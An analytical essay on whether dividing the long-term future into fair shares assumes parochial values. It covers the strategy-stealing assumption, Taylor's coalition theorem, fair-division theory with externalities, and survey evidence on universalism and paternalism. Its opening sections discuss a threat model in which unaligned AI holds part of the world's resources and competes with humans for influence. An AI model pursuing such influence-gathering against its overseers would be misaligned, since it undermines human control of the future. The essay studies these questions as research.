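# Whether dividing the future into fair shares assumes that people care only about their own share

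## What does strategy-stealing promise, and to whom?

People disagree about what the long-term future should contain, and they may never agree. One proposal is to divide the future among groups, such as nations, religious communities or schools of moral thought. Each group would keep its initial proportion of influence and decide alone how to use its part of the world. Share-preserving pluralism is a name for any settlement of this kind. It is attractive because no group has to defeat the others to get at least part of a future it likes.

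Neighbours already live like this on a small scale. One grows roses, another grows beans, and neither loses anything by the other's choice. But suppose a third neighbour believes that nobody should keep hens in cages. Being able to keep caged hens out of her own garden gives her very little of what she wants, because nearly all the hens live elsewhere. Even an equal division of the land suits the rose-grower much better than it suits her. The question is whether the hope for a fair division of the future depends on most people being like the rose-grower, and what happens to those who are not.

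A group must keep its share of the future to benefit from it. A much-discussed argument that groups can keep their shares comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend.

### The 99-to-1 argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a case where humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals nobody intended, controls the other 1%. Humans might then hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources go to things they like.

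The reason is symmetry. Split the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, no group should expect to end up with less than the AI does. There are a hundred equal parties, so each should expect a hundredth of the final influence, and the 99 human groups together should expect 99%. (Christiano took this reasoning from Jessica Taylor's work on coalitions in games.)

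The argument works only if the human groups can do as well as the AI, a premise Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size can do something equivalent and end up with about as much flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using the one that the opponent could have used.

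Flexible influence is power or resources whose holder can decide later how to use them. Money is the clearest example, but land and computing capacity also count to the extent that they serve many purposes. Flexibility matters because an AI built to fill the universe with paperclips (the field's stock example of a worthless goal) has a fixed goal from the start, while humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. If the only effective way to gain influence were to commit early to a final purpose, humans would have to choose badly or fall behind. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, they can gather influence effectively now and decide later what to do with it.

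The strategy-stealing assumption is quite plausible for ordinary resource-gathering. Christiano noted that an AI working for humans can make money the same way an unaligned AI does and put the proceeds in a different account. Other strategies are harder to copy. A majority can copy a minority that gets ahead by working mainly with people who share its values, but not the reverse. A parliament's obscure rules may give one set of values opportunities that no other set has. Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and thought the most important was a failure of alignment. If the only clever AI people can build is one designed to make paperclips, building it is a good plan only for people who value paperclips. He concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to serve as a working approximation.

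The starting percentages are a generous assumption. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on the post that if humans had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and did not fight among themselves, they would probably keep at least that share. He was less sure how the world would reach that position, because in the scenarios that usually worried him, people deploy unaligned AI and it ends up with most of the resources.

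### From a kept share to a good outcome

Christiano's example contains two steps. The first is that if each group can match what any other group of its size can do, each keeps its share of influence. The second is that if humans keep 99% of the influence, things go about 99% as well as humans could wish. The strategy-stealing assumption, as Christiano defined it, covers only the first step. His initial hope, about resources going to things humans like, requires both.

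Wei Dai, a frequent critic in the discussion below the post, noticed the gap. Christiano had explained that he wanted a premise for arguments of the form "Under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome." Dai asked whether the premise was only that humans can capture a similar amount of flexible influence, or also that the universe and human values are such that capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. He guessed that Christiano meant the stronger premise, said that people (himself included) slide between the two, and suggested giving them separate names.

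The distinction matters because the narrow claim can be true while the strong one is false. In Dai's example, the best outcomes may depend on a few momentous decisions that a civilisation must make early, measured by how much computation it has done rather than by the date. A group that spends the race gathering resources and puts off these decisions could then keep its whole share and still lose much of what it cared about. In a less exotic case, a group could keep its whole share and still be disappointed because some of what it cares about happens in other people's shares.

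In Christiano's rough model, the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are achievable and how much influence stands behind each set of preferences. He expected groups eventually to reach an efficient outcome, one that no change could improve in everybody's eyes, so the remaining question is which efficient outcome they pick. A share of influence in this model is a weight in a joint decision about everything. Share-preserving pluralism converts that weight into control over part of the world. Little is lost if nobody cares what happens in the other parts. But if some people do care, having a tenth of the say over the whole world differs from having full control of a tenth of it, and a group could reasonably want one and not the other.

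### Losing a share and being let down by one

Most of the literature on strategy-stealing is about why copying a rival's strategy might not preserve one's share. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put this worry in a general form in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). A utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, and a paperclip maximizer can compete for resources in exactly the same way and differ only at the end, when one makes happy beings and the other makes paperclips. Neither has an edge over the other. But the agents Carlsmith called locusts want to consume resources as fast as possible, for no further purpose. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The utilitarian cannot copy this without destroying the resources she needs to create wellbeing. She also cannot negotiate a slower race, because the burning is what the locust wants.

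Carlsmith concluded that the assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition. How much this matters depends on unsettled facts about conflict in space. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage, in which case locusts could not take much from anyone who reached a galaxy first.

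Even if this problem were solved and every group were certain to keep its share, people might still object to what happens in other groups' shares. Carlsmith came close to this issue when an audience member proposed allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. He replied that one would want to exclude sadists too, but called them "a separate thing" because they are not necessarily competitive. A sadist who holds 1% of the universe and never expands takes nothing from anyone else's share, but people still object to what happens inside his.

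The discussion of Christiano's post touches on this only briefly. Lukas Finnveden's comment sorted the possible failures into three types: some goals make influence easier to gather, some contests are not zero-sum, and humans want things besides long-term influence. He mentioned groups that want other groups to have fewer resources, but he was concerned that they might try to shrink the total, which is again a worry about how much each party ends up with.

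The question would no longer matter if everybody eventually came to want the same things, because each group would then approve of what the others did. *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go, gives reasons not to count on this. Moral views that are close today may end up far apart, because humanity has developed them only a little so far. People who value pleasure and people who value the satisfaction of preferences can agree today on curing diseases. With far more power over what lives are like, the first group might steer towards an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would regard as a loss. The essay argues that the remaining disagreements would probably be enough for one side's ideal future to lack most of the value that the other side sees as possible. This assumes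 that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, which not everyone will accept. Someone who thinks many different futures are about equally good has less reason to object to what other groups do.

### Values that stop at the border

Four terms make the problem easier to state.

A *domain* is the part of the world where a settlement lets one group decide what happens. A householder's domain is the house and garden, while in the futures that Christiano and Carlsmith discuss, a domain may be a cluster of galaxies.

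A *parochial value* concerns only what happens in the holder's own domain. Wanting roses by one's own front door is an example. The term is not meant as a criticism. A parochial value can be generous or noble, as when a community wants its own members to live in piety and mutual care and has no view about how anyone else lives.

A *value about the whole* concerns what happens everywhere, including in other groups' domains. A common example is the wish for factory farming to end. Someone with this wish cares equally about hens on her own land and hens on a stranger's.

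A *meddling preference* is a preference about what others do within their own domain, such as wishing that the man next door would stop drinking in his own kitchen. A complaint that his singing wakes the street is not a meddling preference, because the noise enters other people's houses and even someone with purely parochial values would object to it.

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ stand for what happens in each of n domains. Group i's value is parochial if only xᵢ affects how well the group thinks things have gone, and it is a value about the whole if the entire list does. A group with a value about the whole therefore has meddling preferences once the domains are divided among groups. Someone who opposes factory farming, for example, will want her neighbour not to practise it. But a meddling preference need not come from a value about the whole, since a man may want one particular neighbour to stop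 drinking and not care about drinkers in general. "Meddling" is also an unfair word for some of these preferences, since they include the wish that a neighbour not keep slaves.

Christiano saw this difficulty and discussed it in the seventh item on his list, "value-sensitive bargaining", which begins with a group of powerful agents deciding together what to do with the universe. He doubted that the result would look like "they all control their own slice of the universe" and make independent decisions. He expected opportunities for trade, possibly destructive conflict, and meddling preferences, meaning that one agent cares what another does with its part of the universe. The outcome may then depend on complicated bargaining, and a majority may be unable to copy what a minority does, for instance if the minority makes threats. He had no strong view about how serious this problem was, though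 he could imagine that it was a big deal.

The strategy-stealing assumption itself is a narrow claim about influence. It doesn't specify what anyone wants influence for, so it doesn't take parochial values for granted. Christiano also allowed for groups interfering with how others use their resources. His post mentions votes that could overrule certain uses, and it ends by observing that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. Still, he raised meddling preferences as something that might disrupt the bargaining, and with it the proportions in which groups get their way. His discussion of bargaining leaves open whether a group that kept its exact proportion would have reason to be content with it.

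### Being parochial is not the same as being easily satisfied

It is tempting to think that the people who fit comfortably into a divided world are the ones with modest wants. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay that proposes dividing the cosmos among different values, shows why modesty helps. The essay calls some values "mundane", such as weekend parties, the admiration of friends and raising children. These are satisfied at a human scale, and another thousand galaxies would add nothing to them. "Exotic" values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, grow in proportion to the resources available. Give the mundane values the region around Earth and the exotic ones the distant galaxies, and each might get 99% of what it wants. (The essay puts the chance of something like this happening at only about 5%.)

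This makes a division easy to agree on, because a group that has had enough will part with the rest cheaply. But how much a group wants is one matter, and where the things it cares about are located is another. All four combinations occur:

| | Wants a limited amount | Wants as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Cares only about its own domain** | Parties and children at home | Copies of oneself, filling every galaxy one owns |
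| **Cares about the whole** | That tigers survive somewhere; one wild population would do | As much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs |

People tend to overlook the top right cell. A group there may be greedy without limit and will bargain hard over the size of its share, but once the borders are fixed, it has no reason to object to how its neighbours use theirs. By contrast, the group that wants tigers to survive asks for almost nothing, but if it has no tigers of its own, whether it gets what it wants depends entirely on what others do.

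One person can hold both kinds of value, and the one about the whole can matter more even when it is much weaker. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself or with something that everybody values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. She wants as much as possible of both, but she values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the same quantity of flourishing civilisation. Other people's simulations of themselves are worth practically nothing to her.

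If her own galaxy, full of her own simulations, is worth 1 to her, a galaxy of flourishing civilisations is worth only 0.001, so she will choose the simulations if she considers only her own galaxy. But she values flourishing wherever it exists. If the other 999,999 owners devote their galaxies to it, their choices are worth about 1,000 to her, and if they all copy themselves instead, about zero. She controls her whole share in both cases, but her use of it accounts for only about a thousandth of what is at stake for her.

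## Does a proportional share deliver proportional value to a group that cares about the whole?

The theorem behind the 99-to-1 argument covers only how much each group controls. The value a group gets from keeping its share also depends on what the group cares about, and a simple model can show when that value is proportional to the share.

### What Taylor proved

Jessica Taylor proved the theorem in her post *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action and receives a share of something. An unknown fact about the world, X, may also affect the shares. No share is negative, and the shares sum to 1. The game is symmetric if the shares depend on the actions and not on who takes them, so that players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

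The theorem concerns a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. Given the policies of the other coalitions, it has a policy that secures at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever X turns out to be. With k = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the shares. The proof is short:

1. Treat everybody outside the coalition as a single rival group.
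2. Divide the coalition into k − 1 teams, each as large as the rival. Any players left over can do what they like.
3. Let each team draw its actions at random from the same distribution that the rival uses, independently of the other teams.
4. There are now k groups of equal size behaving in the same way. By symmetry they all expect the same share, whatever X is.
5. Since shares are never negative and sum to 1, k equal shares can be at most 1/k each. The rival therefore expects at most 1/k, and the coalition gets the rest.

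The teams never need to coordinate with each other. Taylor thought this mattered because a small group can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that required 99% of the players to keep a common secret would not be very believable.

The coalition needs to know its rivals' policies to copy them. Taylor considered this a major problem, because the best way to gather resources depends on where a group is and what it already has. If a rival gets rich by buying the harbour next to its factory, a group with no coastline has to work out the equivalent move, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

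The guarantee is also less than proportional for majorities whose size falls between two thresholds. A coalition with 60% of the players passes the threshold for k = 2 but not for k = 3, so the theorem guarantees it only half of the shares. A commenter on the post pointed out that no stronger guarantee is possible. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, everyone who chose the more popular colour pays 1, and the rest divide the money equally. (If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays.) Two allies choose different colours. Their three opponents lose 3 in total if they all choose blue, and 0.5 if they split two and one, which is the best they can do. Adding 1 to each player's payoff and dividing by 5 turns this into a unit-sum game, in which the three opponents are 60% of the players but can get only 50% of the shares.

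A minority has no guaranteed share, even in a symmetric game. Taylor's other theorem describes such a game, in which any majority can take almost everything. Players choose a number from 1 to k, and those who chose the most popular number divide the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number always wins, while each outsider has only a 1 in k chance of guessing it. So a group with 30% or 10% of the world's resources can't rely on symmetry and needs an agreement or institution to protect its share. Share-preserving pluralism would be such an agreement. Suppose that it works perfectly and every group keeps exactly what it started with.

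### From shares to value

Divide the world into domains, one for each group, with sizes s₁, s₂, … that sum to 1. Write vᵢ(j) for the value that group i puts on the use group j makes of its domain, per unit of size. Group i's utility, a number for how good it finds the whole outcome, is then

uᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼ · vᵢ(j)

that is, the size of each domain times the value group i sees in its use, added up over all domains. Set each group's scale so that an empty universe is worth 0 and a universe filled with the group's favourite use is worth 1.

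Suppose group A holds 60% of the future, B 30% and C 10%. A builds observatories, B builds car racetracks, and C builds animal sanctuaries. Each group values its favourite use at 1, wherever it occurs, and the other two at 0. Then A's utility is 0.60, B's is 0.30 and C's is 0.10, so each group gets value in exact proportion to its share.

None of these groups is parochial. C, for instance, would be delighted if B turned its racetracks into sanctuaries. C still gets its full tenth, because the racetracks neither add to C's utility nor reduce it. One could call this an *indifferent* value about the whole, meaning that the group would like its own favourite everywhere but doesn't mind what others do instead.

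Now let B replace the racetracks with arenas where animals fight to the death, and suppose C values this use at −5. This means that C would need five sanctuaries to make up for one arena of the same size. A universe that was five-sixths sanctuaries and one-sixth arenas would be no better to C than an empty one. C's utility is now

0.10 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × (−5) = 0.10 − 1.50 = −1.40

C has kept its entire share, but by its own values the result is worse than an empty universe. We can call this an *aversive* value about the whole.

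A larger share barely helps C. Its utility rises only to −1.30 if it doubles its domain at A's expense, and to −0.80 if it takes over everything A has. C now cares much more about who loses land than about who gains it. Moving one percentage point of the world from A to C raises C's utility by 0.01, while moving a point from B to A raises it by 0.05, even though C gains no land.

Much milder dislikes than −5 can also leave a small group worse off than an empty universe would. If C values the arenas at −a, its utility is 0.10 − 0.30a, which is negative when a exceeds one third. In general, if a group values its favourite use at 1 and another use at −a, it would prefer an empty universe when a exceeds the group's own share divided by the share that goes to the disliked use. For a group with 1% of the world that dislikes what the other 99% is doing, this threshold is about 0.01.

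Under the same formula, large groups lose much less, which matters for Christiano's original case. If humans hold 99% and value what an unaligned AI does with its 1% at −5, they still get 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94. The AI's use would have to be 99 times as bad as the humans' own use is good to cancel out all the value. Some moral views hold that extreme suffering can be that bad, and on those views the 1% matters a great deal. On most other views, aversion is a minor problem for a group that holds nearly everything. It is far more serious for the many small groups that a pluralist settlement is supposed to protect.

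Groups can also like each other's work. In the version with racetracks, if every group values every other group's use at 0.5, A gets 0.80, B gets 0.65 and C gets 0.55. The utilities add up to 2, and each group's utility is greater than its share. C gains the most because other groups hold nine-tenths of the world, which is also why it had the most to lose.

### When values do not add up

So far a group's utility has been a sum, in which each domain contributes separately. Some values are instead *all-or-nothing* about the whole. For example, an abolitionist group's only aim might be that nobody anywhere is a slave. Its utility would be 1 if no domain had slaves and 0 if any did. If the group received 99% of the world and the owner of the last 1% kept slaves, its utility would still be 0.

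A group that wants no slavery anywhere fares badly even if nearly everybody agrees with it. Suppose a hundred owners each decide independently, and each has a 99% chance of keeping no slaves. The chance that all hundred keep none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a thousand owners, it is less than one in ten thousand. Dividing the world among more owners can therefore leave a group that needs unanimity with almost no chance of getting what it wants, though it makes no difference to a group with an additive value if the proportions stay the same.

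Probably few people are all-or-nothing in this strict sense. Most who say that slavery must exist nowhere would still prefer a world with a thousand slaves to one with a million, so they are aversive but assign slavery a very large negative value. An aversive group gains from every domain that gives up the practice, while a strictly all-or-nothing group gains only from a common floor that covers every domain, or from a chance of one, such as a lottery for control of the whole.

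Here is how C's utility depends on its share under each kind of value. B's share stays at 30%, and any land C gains comes from A. In the all-or-nothing row, C wants no arenas anywhere.

| C's value about the whole | C holds 10% | C holds 20% | C holds 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to other uses | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Likes other uses at 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Aversive: B's arenas at −5 | −1.40 | −1.30 | −0.80 |
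| All-or-nothing: no arenas anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A group can also get more than proportional value from its share. People who want tigers to survive somewhere get everything they want from one suitable forest, whether they own 1% of the world or 50%.

A proportional share can fail to deliver proportional value even to a group that cares only about its own share. Suppose group C wants to build a single structure in its own domain that would take a fifth of all the matter in the world, and cares about nothing else. If C receives only a tenth, it can't build the structure, so its share has no value to it.

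Parochial values are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a proportional share to deliver proportional value. C could care about the whole and still get its tenth of the value, or be entirely parochial and get none. The step from shares to value requires that utility add up across domains in proportion to their size, and that the group be indifferent, on balance, to what others do. A group's utility is its own share plus whatever the other domains contribute, so it gets at least its share whenever that contribution is zero or positive. If C valued B's arenas at −1 and A's observatories at 0.5, the two would cancel and C's utility would again be 0.10.

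This requirement is weaker than parochialism, which makes the 99-to-1 argument more robust than critics might expect. The requirement is still demanding, because anyone who thinks that some uses of a galaxy are terrible, and that other people are likely to choose them, does not meet it.

A group that gets its share of value may also do poorly, as the galaxy owners did when they filled their domains with copies of themselves. If all three groups valued a fourth use, parkland, at 0.7, then a world of parkland would give each group 0.7. That is more than even A gets when each group builds its own favourite.

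### When the total is not fixed

Taylor's theorem requires the shares to always sum to 1, as they have in the examples so far. Wei Dai has objected that real contests, especially technological races, do not meet this condition. He was puzzled that people concerned with AI safety rely so widely on strategy-stealing, and offered a small game to show what can go wrong even among agents who care only about outcomes.

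Ada and Ben play a game in which at most one of them can win and both may be ruined. Ada values her own victory at 3, Ben's at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. Ben values his own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Ada moves first. She can surrender, which gives Ben the victory, pass, or press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining them both. If she passes, Ben gets the same three options with the roles reversed. If he passes too, each has a 50% chance of winning.

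One solves the game from the end:

- If Ben gets the button, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so he presses.
- Ada can foresee this. Passing is therefore worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her.
- Pressing the button herself is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- Surrendering is worth 2.

So Ada surrenders, and Ben gets everything without doing anything. Both players have the same button with the same odds, and Ada has the first chance to use it. Nothing prevents her from copying Ben's strategy of risking ruin. But Ben considers ruin no worse than losing, whereas Ada considers it worse because she would have quite liked Ben to win.

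The trouble arises only when a threat to everybody is combined with unequal concern about it. If Ada saw no value in Ben's winning, surrender would be worth 0 to her and she would press the button. If the button carried no risk of ruin, and gave the presser a 60% chance of winning and the other player 40%, pressing would be worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 to Ada, and she would press it then too.

This complicates the optimistic case in which groups like each other's work. Once a settlement has fixed the shares, a group only gains from liking what the others do, but while the shares are still being negotiated, that liking weakens its bargaining position. A group that would be fairly happy with its rival's victory has more to lose from a fight. Indifferent groups, which fit the 99-to-1 argument best once the shares are fixed, have Ben's advantage during the bargaining.

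Lukas Finnveden had made a related point under Christiano's post. In *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, he counted threats to destroy value among the ways a contest can fail to be zero-sum. (Subtracting 1/n from every player's share turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum one, so the two conditions are equivalent.) He also described how small groups can end up with more than their original proportion. Everybody benefits when nobody raises the risk of extinction, but a small group has less reason than a large one to spend resources on this. Small groups can leave that spending to the large ones and put the resources they save into growth.

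People disagree about how far the real future departs from a fixed total. One reply to Dai was that if people had essentially solved alignment, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for those who care about the long term, since they want long-run resources and the supply of these is roughly fixed. Dai answered with another model, in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning what they have. Each wins a part of the new galaxy proportional to its share of the burning. In equilibrium, each player burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of its property, and wins half of the new galaxy. Each ends with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had agreed to split the new galaxy without a race. The race destroys a quarter of the total resources and leaves each player's share of the remainder at half.

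The sceptics of this model thought that a civilisation could probably send out probes at close to the maximum speed using a tiny fraction of its resources, so burning more would gain it very little. That is a question about physics, and nobody in the exchange claimed to have settled it. Even if the sceptics are right, the button game still applies, because it requires only a credible way to ruin things for everyone.

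### What counts as a fair share when people care about other people's shares

Mathematicians have studied a closely related problem called cake cutting, where the cake stands for any divisible resource, such as land, whose parts people value differently. For decades they assumed that each person cares only about her own piece. Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang (2013) dropped this assumption in *Externalities in Cake Cutting*. In their model, each person has a separate valuation for every possible recipient, so she can assign one value to a piece of land if she gets it and another if her neighbour does. If one can predict what each recipient will do with the land, these valuations play the same role as the numbers vᵢ(j) above.

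Proportionality traditionally requires that each of n people receive a piece worth at least 1/n of the whole cake to her. Brânzei and colleagues redefined it so that each person should get at least 1/n of the value she would get from her favourite allocation, which may not be the one that gives her the whole cake. A farmer with poor equipment might prefer that a better-equipped neighbour get most of the land, if the harvest benefits everyone.

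They also adapted envy-freeness, the standard that nobody should prefer another person's piece to her own. An allocation is *swap envy-free* if nobody would gain by exchanging pieces with someone else. It is *swap stable* if, in addition, nobody would gain from any exchange between two other people.

These two standards treat meddling preferences differently. In one of the paper's examples, the first of three people cares only about which of the other two gets which piece, and she gets a value of zero because they have the pieces the wrong way round for her. No exchange involving her own piece would help, so the allocation is swap envy-free. If the other two exchanged pieces, she would get everything she wants and they would lose everything they have. Swap stability rules out this allocation because it counts her preference about their pieces.

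If valuations are continuous and never negative, a swap-stable allocation always exists and needs at most (n − 1)n² cuts, which is 18 for three people. It can be made by cutting the cake into small pieces and mixing them so that every person's bundle is worth the same under every valuation, so no exchange can make a difference. Brânzei and colleagues also proved that when valuations are never negative, any swap-stable allocation of the whole cake is proportional in their sense.

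A fair allocation exists, but finding one can be hard. If the person dividing the cake can ask about only one valuation at a time, no finite procedure is guaranteed to find a proportional division of the whole cake, even for two people. With n people, a simple procedure can still guarantee each person 1/n² of her best outcome, which for ten people is a hundredth instead of a tenth.

Brânzei and colleagues left negative valuations for later work and warned that these invalidate some of the positive results. If groups A, B and C each get a third of a uniform cake and B still runs its arenas, the allocation is swap stable, because exchanging identical pieces changes nothing. But C's utility is (1 + 0 − 5)/3, or about −1.33, far below the third of its best outcome that proportionality requires. The proof that swap stability implies proportionality works by showing that each person gets at least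 the average of what she would get if the whole cake went to each person in turn. That average is always at least 1/n of her best outcome when no valuation is negative, but C's negative valuation lowers its average to about −1.33.

The swap tests miss C's complaint because swapping pieces changes who is where, and C objects to what B does wherever B is. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (Connor, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether one person envies another depends only on how much they value having an item themselves over the other person having it. C's envy of B therefore reflects how much better it is for C to hold land than for B to hold it. It can't reflect how much C would gain if land passed from B to A, although in the 60/30/10 example C valued that five times as much as getting land from A.

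Connor and colleagues studied items that cannot be split, such as paintings or patents. Exact envy-freeness is often impossible with such items, as when two people want the same painting, so researchers settle for *envy-freeness up to one item*: any person's envy of another would disappear if one ignored a single item. Such an allocation always exists when people care only about their own items, but it may not exist when there are externalities. The number of items one may have to ignore then grows with the square root of the number of people, so with 10,000 people it is on the order of a hundred. This remains true when every valuation is either 0 or 1, and even when all the externalities concern items going to one person.

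Caring about other people's pieces also makes honesty harder to secure. If a settlement compensates C for B's arenas, C has a reason to exaggerate how much it hates them. In *Truthful Cake Cutting Mechanisms with Externalities*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2015) studied a restricted case in which each person's gain or loss from another's piece is a percentage of the value that the other reports for it. Even there, they found that truthful methods fail under natural assumptions. For their own setting, Connor and colleagues give a randomised method under which nobody can expect to gain by lying, but its guarantee is weaker, with the number of items one may have to ignore growing in proportion to the number of people.

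The fair-share standard of Brânzei and colleagues cannot be met for someone in C's position. Their paper gives everyone equal weight, but one can adapt the definition so that each group should get its own percentage of its best outcome. A then needs 60% of the world and B needs 30%, but C would need 160% to reach a utility of 0.10 despite B's arenas.

Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities*, found the same problem in a small example. Two people divide three items. Each gets 0 from an item she holds and −100 from an item the other holds. Somebody must end up with at most one item and a value of −200 or worse. Her best possible outcome is 0, and one more item wouldn't bring her up to that. They proposed a different measure, the *general fair share*, which starts from a person's worst possible outcome and adds 1/n of the distance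 from there to her best. An allocation that meets this standard to within one item always exists, even with negative valuations. People can reach one by taking turns, each deciding who gets the remaining item whose recipient matters most to her.

The guarantee still holds because the standard is now much easier to meet. For C, the worst outcome is a universe full of arenas, worth −5, and the best is a universe full of sanctuaries, worth 1. With a weight of 10%, C's general fair share is −5 + 0.10 × 6 = −4.40. Its actual utility of −1.40 is well above this. Any group that controls its proportion of the world and puts it to its favourite use will reach its general fair share, since the rest of the world can't be worse than the worst outcome. The standard also falls as C's aversion grows. If C valued the arenas at −10, its utility would drop to −2.90, but its general fair share would drop to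 −8.90.

Aziz and colleagues also discuss a stricter standard from earlier work, which requires that each person get at least the average of her values over all possible recipients. When recipients are weighted by the groups' shares, this average is exactly −1.40 for C, which is also C's expected value from a lottery that gives the whole world to one group with odds equal to the shares. C has therefore received what it is due by this standard, although it would still prefer an empty universe.

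## How many people hold values about the whole?

Group C did badly because it strongly objected to what another group did on that group's own land. If hardly anybody has values like C's, dividing the future would suit nearly everyone. Researchers haven't surveyed people about how much they would mind what happens in a galaxy they don't own, but they have measured how much people care about strangers, how readily they restrict a stranger's choices, and how they treat those who disagree with them about right and wrong.

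### Caring about strangers

The broadest evidence comes from *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), which used the Gallup World Poll to survey 63,788 people in 60 countries. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000 (scaled to national income) between two other people with the same standard of living. In two questions, the choice was between a random stranger from the respondent's country and someone closer, such as a relative, a friend or a person of the same religion. In a third, it was between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world.

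About 27% of respondents split the money equally, and 6% always gave everything to the closer person. Another 60% favoured the closer person without giving them everything, and the remaining 7% gave slightly more to the stranger. The average share for the more distant person ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Nationality accounted for only about 8% of the variation between individuals.

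Most of those who favoured the closer person seem to think they are right to do so. Half of the respondents were asked what they considered morally right, and this wording lowered the closer person's average share by only 0.6 percentage points, from 63.4%.

Respondents could not keep any of the money, so the split measures only how much they care about one recipient relative to the other. Purely parochial people could therefore be more common than the 6% who gave the more distant person nothing. In the model that Cappelen and colleagues use, the closer person's share is a/(a + b), where a is the weight the respondent gives to that person's welfare and b is the weight for the stranger's. Someone with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 splits the money equally, as does someone with weights of 0.001 and 0.001, who hardly cares about anybody but herself. Equal splitters were only about 6 percentage points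 more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave everything to the closer person.

Caring about strangers' welfare is also different from wanting a say in how they live. Someone the survey classes as a universalist may think people's lives go well when they get what they themselves want. She has a value about the whole, but she will be pleased when other groups use their domains as they like. A father who would give all $1,000 to his family counts as parochial in the survey, but he may want blasphemy banned in every country on Earth, in which case he would object to a divided world.

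### Restricting a stranger's choice

Experiments on paternalism (restricting people for their own good) come closer to measuring meddling preferences. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) recruited 303 people in Cologne as "Choice Architects", who decided which options a later participant, the Chooser, could have. One menu offered €15 in six months, €2 today plus €9 in six months, or €4 today plus €2 in six months. Architects could remove any options as long as they left at least one. These decisions did not affect the Architects' own pay.

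On average across the menus, Architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient one only 5.1% of the time. They did this even though they could send the Chooser a message or mark an option as inadvisable. Removing an option did not spare him a struggle with temptation, because he ranked all three without knowing which were available. But 38.3% of the Architects never removed anything, and one explained that although he had a strong opinion, he would not dictate anyone's choice.

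In 65% of the cases where Architects withheld an option, they said the smaller menu was better for the Chooser. They also gave more freedom to an impatient Chooser who said he was happy that way than to one who said he regretted it. But patient Architects imposed more patience than impatient ones did, and both kinds tended to overestimate how closely other people's choices would resemble their own. Some of this interference might therefore disappear if people understood each other better. The rest reflects a view about how others ought to live, which more information may not change.

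The same participants answered questions about taxing unhealthy products and regulating high-interest loans in a neighbouring country. Architects who restricted more in the laboratory also tended to favour these policies, and lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes there. These are preferences about what people in another country do, and the policies would not affect the participants themselves.

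A larger American study found more reluctance to take a choice away. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, ran two experiments with more than 14,000 people. In the first, 8,004 participants each learned about a stranger who was about to choose an even chance of $10 or nothing over a guaranteed $4. The stranger had misunderstood the odds and would have preferred the $4 if he had known them. Some participants could give him the $4, which took away his choice. Others could tell him the true odds and let him choose.

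About a third of the people who could take the choice away did so, while more than 85% of those who could correct the mistake did. The share who took the choice away was 33.5% when the stranger had miscalculated the odds and 30.0% when he had received false information. Republicans and non-Republicans behaved almost identically, which may mean that political disputes about paternalism mostly concern whether the policies work.

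After a second experiment, Bartling and colleagues estimated that 34.4% of Americans are *libertarian paternalists*, who will help people get what they want, but not by restricting them. Another 52.9% are *welfarists*, who judge an intervention only by whether it makes the person better off. The welfarists include a group, 17.5% of the population, whose view of what is good for the stranger differs from the stranger's own preference.

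It would be a mistake to count the two-thirds who left the choice alone as parochial, because many of them care about other people's freedom, which can also be a value about the whole. A person who values everyone's freedom would have a strong reason to object if the owner of a distant domain gave its inhabitants no choices.

Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues found similar attitudes in *Paternalism Across the World*, a survey of about 60,000 people in 58 countries. People generally preferred soft paternalism, which leaves choices open, to hard paternalism, which restricts them. Attitudes varied strikingly within and between countries, and some of this variation was related to economic development. The questions concern government interventions, according to the study's registered plan, *Paternalistic Preferences Across the World* (Bartling 2022). A person's answer may therefore depend on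 her trust in her government, which the plan lists as a separate measure, as well as on her attitude to other people's choices.

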